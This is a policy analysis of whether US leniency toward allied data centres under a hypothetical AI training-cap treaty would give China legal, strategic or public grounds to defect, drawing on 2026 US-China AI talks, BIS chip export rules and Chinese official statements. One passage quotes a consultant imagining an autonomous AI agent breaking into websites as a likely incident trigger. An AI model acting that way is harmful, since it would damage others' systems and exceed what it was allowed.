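# Whether US Exemptions for Allies Would Give China Grounds to Break an AI Agreement

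## What the question means and where US-China talks stand

An AI limits agreement would be a treaty under which the United States, China and perhaps other states cap or pause some AI training or the computing power behind it. No such treaty exists. If governments ever negotiate one, the United States will have to decide how strictly to apply the limits to data centres in friendly places such as the Gulf monarchies, Israel and the European Union, and China will watch how it treats them.

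Suppose the United States and China have agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a single AI model. A large data centre in a Gulf state then trains a model using well over that limit. Chinese diplomats raise the matter in Washington, but US officials already know about it and take no action. American chips keep arriving at the site, and no American official criticises the host government. Does China now have grounds to break the agreement?

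That depends on whether the Gulf state had signed the treaty, who was renting the machines, and above all what "grounds" means, none of which is specified in the story.

### Compute, and why a treaty might cap it

The cap in the story applies to compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the number of seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100, would together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second if the developer achieved 40% of their full speed. They would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 29 days.

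Negotiators would have practical reasons to choose this quantity, because it depends on chips, which are easier to monitor than data or training methods. Few companies can make advanced chips, large numbers of them need a building with as much electricity as a town, and inspectors can count them. Anyone can copy data and methods over a network, and a better method may be only a few pages of code. The drawback is that methods improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability, and a fixed limit would gradually permit more capable models than its drafters intended.

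Compute is also awkward to cover in a treaty because people can rent it remotely. A company in California or Shanghai can train a model on chips in Abu Dhabi. American policy already treats this as a problem when the customers are Chinese. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked Washington in September 2026 to crack down on remote access to data centres outside China. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But American laboratories could use remote access too. If the treaty's limits applied only to machines on American and Chinese soil, an American laboratory could technically comply while training abroad on partner compute,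 meaning compute in any state that Washington treats as an ally or partner, whoever owns it.

### Three ways to exempt a friend

Washington could show leniency toward partner compute (an exemption, for short) by quite different routes, and they would leave China with different complaints.

Negotiators could write the exemption into the treaty. For example, an annex might let one named Gulf campus train models at up to ten times the cap. China would have signed that annex, presumably in return for something, so it could hardly object later to the campus's existence, though it could object if the campus had grown or its work no longer matched the annex.

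A US partner, such as Israel, could also decline to sign the agreement. It could then train as much AI as it wanted without breaking any commitment, and China would have to direct its complaint at the United States, for selling chips to a country the rules don't cover. China would have known which countries were missing when it joined, but it might not have foreseen how much they would build.

Alternatively, a partner could sign, exceed the cap and escape any penalty. Suppose a European member exceeds the cap and the United States, which had demanded sanctions against an earlier offender, blocks an inspection. China did not consent to this, and the European state is the one that has clearly broken a promise. The Gulf example belongs in this category if the host government had signed, and with the Israeli example if it had not.

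In all of these cases, who the customer is matters a great deal. Renting the machines to an American laboratory, rather than to a Gulf company training a model for Gulf ministries, may put the United States itself in breach, depending on whether the treaty's limits apply to a country's companies or to its territory.

### Three things "grounds" can mean

A legal ground is a reason that treaty law accepts for suspending or leaving an agreement. In the Gulf case, Chinese lawyers might argue that the training job counts as an American breach because an American company ran it, and that the breach is serious enough to entitle China to stop meeting its own obligations.

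A state has a strategic reason to drop the limits when a change in relative power makes keeping them the worse option. If the Gulf model went to American laboratories and extended their lead over Chinese ones from months to years, leaders in Beijing might want to drop the cap even if all their lawyers told them that nobody had violated it.

A public justification is an argument offered to other governments and to citizens. For example, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson could tell audiences in Jakarta and Brasília that the cap binds China but exempts US allies. The exemption might be the real reason for China's decision to break the agreement, or officials might have decided for some other reason and used this argument afterward.

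China could have legal grounds, strategic reasons or public justifications for breaking the agreement without having all three. A data centre that exceeded the cap by 5% to train a model for Arabic-language schools would give the spokesperson a strong public justification but leave the balance of power unchanged. If American laboratories made full use of a generous annex, the agreement could become a bad deal for China without giving it any legal grounds to leave. A single yes or no to the question in the Gulf story would therefore hide most of what matters. The three also require different evidence. Treaty texts and court rulings bear on legal grounds, estimates of who gains how much capability bear on strategic reasons, and the record of what governments have said and what audiences believed bears on public justifications.

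### What China could do about it

Breaking the agreement is the far end of a range. Short of it, Beijing could choose among at least these:

- Protest, in private or in public, or through whatever complaints body the treaty sets up. This costs little and puts the objection on record for later use.
- Refusal of new duties. A treaty of this kind would need regular updating because methods improve. China could keep the existing cap and decline to accept a lower one, or turn down inspections at additional sites.
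- A matching exemption, which is a favour to China's own partner in answer to the American one. If the Gulf campus may exceed the cap, then so may a Chinese-equipped data centre in Pakistan.
- Retaliation on another subject, such as tariffs, mineral exports or military talks, with the AI limits left alone.

China can grant a matching exemption without breaking the rules if the treaty leaves room for one. If the treaty does not, and China promised to help enforce the cap, granting the exemption may itself be a breach.

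Defection means no longer keeping to the agreement's limits. China could withdraw, which would end its membership. It could suspend the agreement, remaining a member but no longer carrying out some or all of its duties, perhaps starting with inspections. It could also breach the agreement without withdrawing, either by openly training above the cap or by violating the terms in secret.

Each form relies on a different kind of ground. If China wants others to accept a suspension as lawful, it needs a legal argument about what the other side did. Withdrawal and open breach are public, so Beijing would want a justification to offer third countries, and an American partner that had gone unpunished would be a convenient one. A secret breach requires only a strategic reason until someone discovers it. China might then cite the Gulf data centre even though it had played no part in the decision, and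 an outside observer would struggle to tell whether it had.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

The real talks are much more modest than the treaty in the story. The last official dialogue on AI took place in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University's security studies centre, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Official contact on AI then lapsed, but Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume it when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, confirmed the agreement on 19 May and said the dialogue was meant to promote AI's development and improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

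Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the current arrangement, which consists of a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel through which each side can alert the other to AI incidents. Each government published its own wording, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two texts match closely except in their name for the subject. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese State Council's text uses "AI" throughout. The White House had announced that both sides would adopt the American term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The disagreement is trivial, but it suggests how much care a text with real obligations would need.

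Berkowitz also pointed out that it was unclear what would count as an incident. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* offered guesses. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such events, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the relationship could support much more than September's results, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can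 catch up.

In November, before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly fuller agenda. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is the closest the published agenda comes to AI development itself, and comparing tests would not require either country to build less. Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI, Mint reported.

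Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and even Bessent's own account leaves its scope uncertain. In remarks carried by The Straits Times, he spoke of "any military decisions" and, moments later, only of major military operations. According to Xinhua's account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent was firm that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. It concerns how armed forces use AI and would leave both sides free to train whatever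 AI systems they liked.

So neither the September arrangement nor the Shenzhen understanding limits development, and neither contains a cap from which Washington could exempt anyone.

On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), updated the following day, found no detail on what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same briefing, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try. If he enforces this, American-owned compute in partner countries will stop growing. The ban would not affect data centres owned by Gulf or European companies, and apparently would not affect existing American ones either.

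### Where each government stands on slowing down

Before those remarks, Washington publicly opposed any slowdown. In September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow its pace and arguing that a global slowdown would need Chinese cooperation. Trump called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Two weeks later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed the new dialogue with China but said it must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump was still rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit, VOA reported, within days of announcing the guardrails. He may distinguish a bargain between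 two leaders from an international regime, or he may have been improvising, and there is no way to tell without a text.

Beijing has used warmer language about international rules, but it has not accepted a cap on training in any of the statements described here. Xi titled his July 2026 speech to a Shanghai AI conference "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). He pressed Trump on human control at the White House in September, as described in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and again in Shenzhen. A government can want rules, safety and human control without wanting less training, and Guo's statement in May put development alongside governance.

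China's reaction to Amodei's essay is the closest thing to a test, though a poor one. The essay called for a slowdown and for Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook full of provisions for containing China, The Korea Times reported. Both were responding to a proposal under which China would slow down and stay behind, so it is unclear from their replies whether China would accept a cap that bound both sides equally. The replies do show that Beijing looks closely at who gains from a limit, and an exemption for American partners would raise that question.

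## What Washington already allows its partners

No treaty yet sets a cap from which Washington could exempt its partners, but Washington already uses export controls to decide who may buy AI chips. These controls are national rules, not treaty obligations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes them under a US statute and can change them without other countries' consent. They give China no rights, so BIS would not break any promise to Beijing if it let Abu Dhabi buy a million chips.

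The rules show how Washington sorts countries when no treaty constrains it. They are an imperfect guide to what it would do under one, because most of them deal with the risk that chips will end up serving China, whereas a cap would limit how much anyone may train. Only one of the rules, which BIS never enforced, put a general ceiling on friendly countries.

### The ceiling that BIS never enforced

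The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last week in office. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted certain security conditions.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could get chips with few restrictions. Buyers in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could expect to be refused. All other countries were in the middle tier, with a limit on the chips each country could get.

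BIS set the ceiling in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP by default through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Large cloud companies could get a special status that exempted them from the national ceilings, but they had to keep at least three-quarters of their computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country.

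The top tier did not include every US partner. Israel, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier. Ten European Union members, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, were in the top tier, while the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, were not.

Most of the rule's duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, amid protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS promised a replacement, but its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS formally repealed the rule in November.

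The United States set a limit for Israel and Poland and dropped it before it had restrained either of them. I would not read too much into this, since a different administration dropped the limit, and industry had protested as well as governments. But under a treaty cap the same partners would have to accept something similar, and they would probably object again.

### The Gulf deals of May 2025

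Trump was touring the Gulf the week his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. The United States and the UAE agreed to deepen their technology cooperation and to launch a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. G42's share alone could have reached 100,000 chips in one year, twice the number of H100s that the rule allowed the whole country by default through 2027.

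Saudi Arabia's deal was smaller. Nvidia and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, announced data centres of up to 500 megawatts, with several hundred thousand chips to be delivered over five years, starting with a batch of 18,000.

An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 1 gigawatt could power about 700,000 of them. At 40% of full speed, as in the earlier example, those chips would pass 10²⁶ operations in about four days.

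Export approvals came much more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42's share is about a third of what it was supposed to receive every year. It is still enough computing power to matter for a treaty, because a GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, and 35,000 of them working together could pass 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. The builders of the Abu Dhabi campus planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026.

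### The UAE's promotion in July 2026

BIS regulations place countries in lettered groups, which determine what exporters may send them without an individual licence. On 10 July 2026, BIS removed the UAE from two groups that restrict goods related to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons, and added it to Country Group A:5. Members of A:5 can receive many military and dual-use goods under a standing exception. The change, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect the same day, without a period for public comment.

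The other members include NATO countries and other allies. The UAE is the only one outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). In these regimes, supplier countries coordinate their controls on conventional arms, missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological materials. Membership is some outside evidence that a country's controls resemble those of other suppliers, but Washington relied on its own judgment for the UAE.

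BIS gave several reasons for that judgment, most of which concern the US relationship with the UAE more than the chips. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its proxies, the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, and its key role in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also said that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and has over $1 trillion invested in the United States. On security, BIS pointed to the UAE's trade controls and to an American export control officer stationed there who works with local authorities.

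Press coverage exaggerated what the UAE had received. Many reports described controlled goods as licence-free for the whole country, whereas the exceptions depend on BIS approving the recipient, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* pointed out. For AI chips, an Emirati buyer still needs a licence unless it is on a short list:

- Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
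- G42 and its cloud business Core42, but only until 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. They can avoid having to reapply by becoming "U.S. companies" before then. Morgan Lewis observed that BIS had not defined what this means.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. Separate restrictions on who may use the chips and for what still apply after approval, so G42 cannot pass them to a blacklisted Chinese company. But neither the list nor the rule around it limits how many chips an approved buyer may have or how large a model it may train.

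### The remote access rule of November 2026

The next rule closed a gap in export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not subject to the controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by Wiley, a Washington law firm. So a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force on 19 November 2026, and the procedure since then has been roughly as follows.

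1. Before shipping advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country, the supplier has to check who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them.
2. It works out how much computing power the site provides, or will provide, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Sites that pool their work over a network count as one.
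3. If the total is above 12 million TPP, the supplier needs a licence, and BIS considers each application on its merits.
4. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the supplier has to resolve the matter before going ahead.
5. The duty stays with the chips after delivery. A data centre that later takes on enough Chinese customers to cross the threshold must get a licence itself, even if somebody else imported the hardware. Those already above it had 90 days.

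Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold applies to Chinese customers using far less computing power than the training runs that the imagined treaty would cap. The threshold is less than half the amount that the Diffusion Rule let companies export without a licence as a low-volume order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

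The rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for Chinese companies, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by using an intermediary. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. WilmerHale noted that the rule does not exempt data centres that American companies operate. Microsoft would therefore need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese laboratory.

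BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because it considers the risk of diversion (unauthorised onward supply to places such as China) too high there. It judges applications case by case, looking at the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States needs no licence, provided that the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the parties, products and quantities. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Malaysia without the case-by-case review that a Malaysian competitor faces.

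The value of that exception became uncertain a day after the rule took effect, when Trump announced his ban on American companies building data centres abroad. If he enforces the ban, the American company may be unable to build the hall.

The rule may also be fragile. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, which WilmerHale took as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. BIS had previously supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale questioned whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

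### What the November rule did to the UAE

Two law firms disagree about whether the UAE's licence requirement is new. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) listed the UAE with the five countries as facing a new requirement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) described the UAE's requirement as carried over from July.

The official texts support A&O Shearman on the substance. The July rule already stated that BIS would continue to enforce the chip licence requirement in the UAE for everyone except approved buyers, and the official summary of the November rule names only the other five countries as additions. Holland & Knight has a point about form. In July, the licence requirement for the most powerful chips still came from the Diffusion Rule and applied worldwide, though BIS enforced it only in certain places. When BIS repealed the worldwide requirement in November,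 it had to name the UAE explicitly to keep the requirement in force there. An Emirati company that needed a licence in October still needs one, and G42 still does not.

According to A&O Shearman, BIS starts from a presumption of approval for the UAE, so even buyers who are not on the list can expect to get their chips.

### Which partners get what

It would be wrong to conclude that Washington is lenient with all its friends, or that it has one scale running from friend to enemy. The treatment changed a good deal between January 2025 and November 2026:

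| Buyer's location | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Licence for advanced AI chips since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Top tier | Not needed |
| Poland | National ceiling | Not needed |
| Israel | National ceiling | Not needed |
| UAE | National ceiling | Not needed by approved buyers; others apply and BIS presumes approval |
| Saudi Arabia | National ceiling | Needed; BIS presumes approval |
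| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | National ceiling | Needed, and decided case by case; not needed by US-headquartered companies |
| China | Refusal | Needed; BIS presumes refusal, except for some less powerful chips |

Israel fought in the same war against Iran that helped earn the UAE its promotion, but Gulf Times reported that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia belongs to A:5. Israel does belong to A:6, another favoured group, whose members have generally been exempt from the chip licence requirement. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) included Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, but not Israel, in its list of countries subject to that requirement in October 2023. An ordinary Israeli company can therefore buy AI chips more easily than an ordinary Emirati one, even though Israel has a lower status for other goods.

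Israeli chip designers are worse off. Under the November rule, a factory needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips, to any destination, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorized". Holland & Knight warned that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, because that status requires headquarters in A:5, in another group of mostly allied states, or in Taiwan. Those without prior approval therefore faced immediate disruption. The UAE meets this location requirement because of its July promotion, although Israel has a far larger chip design industry.

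American companies get uneven treatment too. A company that is not among the eight approved for the UAE, such as Anthropic, needs a licence to receive chips there, but in Malaysia its supplier would only have to file the monthly reports. Pakistan, which was on the 2023 licence list but is not under a US arms embargo, appears to fall under the presumption of approval that A&O Shearman described, while Singapore does not. These differences do not appear to follow a single principle.

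The partners also differ greatly in how much they plan to build, and so in how much they would gain from a treaty exemption. The largest European project is a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, near Paris. MGX, Nvidia, the French AI company Mistral and France's public investment bank announced it in May 2025 and aimed to start operating it in 2028. The European Commission separately proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Israel's announced projects are much smaller. Early in 2025 the Israeli press put a new Nvidia research data centre in the north of the country at about 30 megawatts, or 3% of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

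These are all announced sizes, and they are probably best treated as upper limits for the next few years, since G42's November 2025 authorisation was for 35,000 chips, compared with the 100,000 a year planned. Even so, an exemption for Israel alone would probably cover little computing power, while one for the UAE or the European Union could cover enough to train the most advanced models.

### Security conditions or favouritism

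The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the UAE's treatment by citing the military partnership, the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion, and its promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres. The list of approved buyers supports a further argument about control, since eight of the ten companies on it are American and the other two have an incentive to become American.

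Some of this is convincing. American officials can question Microsoft about a site in Abu Dhabi far more easily than they could question an unknown local operator. G42's approval expires, which gives BIS leverage over its behaviour. The November rule applies equally to Emirati and Malaysian data centres that rent to Chinese customers. BIS also threatened import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status for countries that tolerate evasion, and made no exception for partners.

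But security does not explain everything BIS rewarded. Neither joining a military operation against Iran nor a trillion dollars of investment in the United States protects a data centre in Abu Dhabi from theft. One would also expect a high risk of diversion in the UAE. The Federal Register describes it as a global logistics hub and says BIS works with its authorities to stop illicit procurement networks from exploiting its transport links and favourable status. Singapore is also a logistics hub, yet it received a licence requirement. BIS may have good evidence that Emirati enforcement is better, but neither of its press releases provides any. Nor could a government seeking the UAE's treatment tell from them how much improving its enforcement would count compared with military help or money.

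But the same facts also weaken the charge of pure favouritism. If Washington were simply rewarding its friends, Israel and Saudi Arabia should have joined the UAE in A:5, and Thailand, a US treaty ally, should not be on the list of diversion risks. I think BIS is pursuing several aims (keeping chips from China, selling American technology, rewarding military help and attracting investment) and the UAE happened to do well on most of them.

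The conditions have a more basic weakness for an AI limits agreement, because they are designed to keep American chips from serving China, not to limit what those chips train. A well-guarded campus in Abu Dhabi with no Chinese customers could meet every condition while OpenAI used it to train a model ten times over the cap. An American operator reassures Washington about theft, but it would make this case worse under a treaty because the United States might then be in breach itself.

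## What Chinese officials say about American favouritism

Chinese officials responded to the November 2026 chip rule within a day. Their responses, and the texts on AI governance that Beijing has published since 2023, show the public justifications China could already give for breaking an agreement over an American exemption, some of which use terms that came from Washington.

### "Small yard, high fence"

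US defence secretary Robert Gates complained in April 2010 that his government controlled too many exports to guard the important ones well. Officials were reviewing tens of thousands of applications to sell to European Union and NATO countries, and approving well over 95% of them. Gates proposed "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items" in *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (2010). A White House fact sheet issued the same day came closer to the modern wording, with "high walls around a smaller yard", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Export Control Policy as a Guide to Secrecy Reform*.

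The idea favoured allies from the start, before anyone applied it to China. One of Gates's aims was to make exports to allies easier. He described a British military transport plane that sat disabled in Australia for hours because US law required the Australians to ask Washington for permission before repairing it. His examples of dangerous buyers were a terrorist group and a rogue state.

Gates's prepared remarks do not contain the phrase "small yard, high fence". Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, two American researchers on Chinese technology, credited him with it in an October 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Al Majalla reprinted as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*. They applied it to China, opposing a general separation of the American and Chinese technology industries and proposing a milder policy of choosing a few technologies, protecting them aggressively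 and leaving the rest of the trade alone. Sacks gave the same advice to a House committee in May 2019. One of her conditions for controlling a technology was that only the United States, or countries with similar export controls, developed it.

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, turned the advice into policy. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* traces this to a series of speeches in autumn 2022, and notes that Washington also wanted as large a lead as possible over China in key technologies. In an April 2023 speech at the Brookings Institution, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan said the United States was protecting its foundational technologies "with a small yard and high fence". He rejected Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade", saying the measures covered a narrow slice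 of technology and a few countries intent on challenging America militarily.

The yard probably did not stay small. Triolo pointed out that the October 2022 rules treated 16- and 14-nanometre chip manufacturing as advanced, although leading producers were already working at 7 and 5 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer methods). Washington tightened the limits in October 2023, and again in April 2025, after Nvidia had designed new chips to fit under them. Triolo advises companies on China and wants narrower controls, but Geoffrey Gertz also found the policy inconsistent. He argued in CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024) that it sought both a fundamental shift in the technology contest with China and an undisturbed world economy, and that these goals conflicted.

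Sullivan and his Chinese critics were also partly arguing about different things. He defended the number of products the controls covered, while they objected to the controls' purpose. A government can restrict very few products and still intend to keep a rival behind, and a policy of holding the largest possible lead sounds much like it has that intention.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi took up the phrase on 7 March 2024. China Daily's *Wang Yi warns against creating AI barriers* reported that he called building "a small yard with high fence" in AI a new historic mistake that would hold back the technological development of various nations. Wang was describing a barrier against much of the world, whereas Sullivan had presented it as aimed at a few military challengers. Before Sullivan visited Beijing that August, China's Foreign Ministry said it would raise "development rights" with him, according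 to *Sullivan’s China visit ‘aims to maintain exchange, manage differences’* (Wu, 2024).

Other officials directly accused Washington of containment. Ahead of a visit by Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, a Foreign Ministry official said that Washington was "stubbornly" advancing its strategy and that American measures were creating risks instead of removing them (South China Morning Post's *US is ‘stubbornly’ trying to contain China, Beijing says*). Chatham House's *The Chinese foreign minister’s press conference showed Beijing is still reticent about* (2025) described the idea that the US seeks to contain China as a "core belief" of senior Chinese officials, which Trump's frequent praise for Xi had not changed. That was an outside analyst's reading of a press conference, and officials might not have believed what they said in public.

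### Equal rights and equal rules

China published principles for AI in October 2023, a day after the US Commerce Department announced new limits on chip sales, International Business Times reported. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. In a passage on giving developing countries more of a voice, it calls for "equal rules for all countries". China circulated the Initiative at the United Nations.

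The phrase "equal rules" would best suit a complaint about an exemption. If a treaty capped training at a laboratory in Shanghai while Washington let a campus in Abu Dhabi exceed the cap, a Chinese spokesperson could use the 2023 wording unchanged. The passage on exclusive groups fits less well, because it concerns groups that obstruct others, and an Emirati model trained above the cap does not by itself obstruct anyone. The passage would fit better if Washington exempted its partners while still restricting chip sales to China.

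The equal right to develop AI would be harder for Beijing to use. Under China's own wording, the UAE has that right too, and a cap on training would restrict it for everybody. A Chinese diplomat citing the Initiative could therefore more easily ask for a matching exemption for China and its partners than for the Gulf campus to shut down.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has no counterpart to the passages on exclusive groups and equal rights to develop AI. The plan came out of a Shanghai conference in July 2025 and contains 13 points, most of them practical. Its closest equivalents are calls to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to build an inclusive and fair system of digital governance, with the United Nations as the main channel. The fourth point calls on countries to build data centres and computing power faster and to help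 the Global South (roughly, the developing countries) gain real access to AI.

Beijing wants data centres built faster around the world, so it is badly placed to object to a large one in Abu Dhabi unless a treaty has already made the centre's size or use a violation. Neither text is a treaty, and Beijing would have to adjust its position anyway to sign a cap. But the adjustment would be visible, and Gulf diplomats could cite the 2025 plan against Beijing.

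Chinese officials again warned against the domination of AI in 2026. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi objected to the "overstretching" of national security and said that no single nation should dominate AI, Fortune (2026) reported. DW quoted him as warning of new "historical injustices" in AI, from which he wanted to protect developing countries. In June, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026).

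Such language is useful against Washington, but an agreement to limit AI could make it awkward for Beijing. China and the United States would be setting a ceiling on training, and China would be insisting that smaller countries stay under it. In September 2026 a Chinese reporter asked Mao about the accusation that China develops itself and then blocks the way for poorer countries. She replied that China "never pulls up the ladder", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). The question was about development in general, but a Gulf government told to stop training could easily ask the same about AI.

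### The replies to the chip rules

China's Commerce Ministry condemned the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, the day the Biden administration announced it. The ministry accused Washington of violating international trade rules and promised to take necessary measures to defend China's interests.

Two Chinese ministries responded to the November 2026 rule on 17 November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and interfering in China's normal trade and technological cooperation with other countries, Global Times reported. He called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the application of US law to people and companies outside US territory. He also said the rule ran counter to the common understandings between the two sides, and that China would take "necessary measures".

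The Commerce Ministry went a little further, asking Washington to return to consultation and cooperation and then threatening countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. It too said the rule went against understandings, which it attributed to the two countries' leaders.

This accusation resembles what China might say about a broken treaty, but neither statement, as reported, specified the understandings. They could have been the 2025 trade truce, which was due to expire in January, or something Trump and Xi had said to each other in May or September. This vagueness makes the accusation easy to make and hard to refute. Under a written cap, China would have to point to an article and explain how Washington had violated it, which would make it easier to tell whether the accusation was sound.

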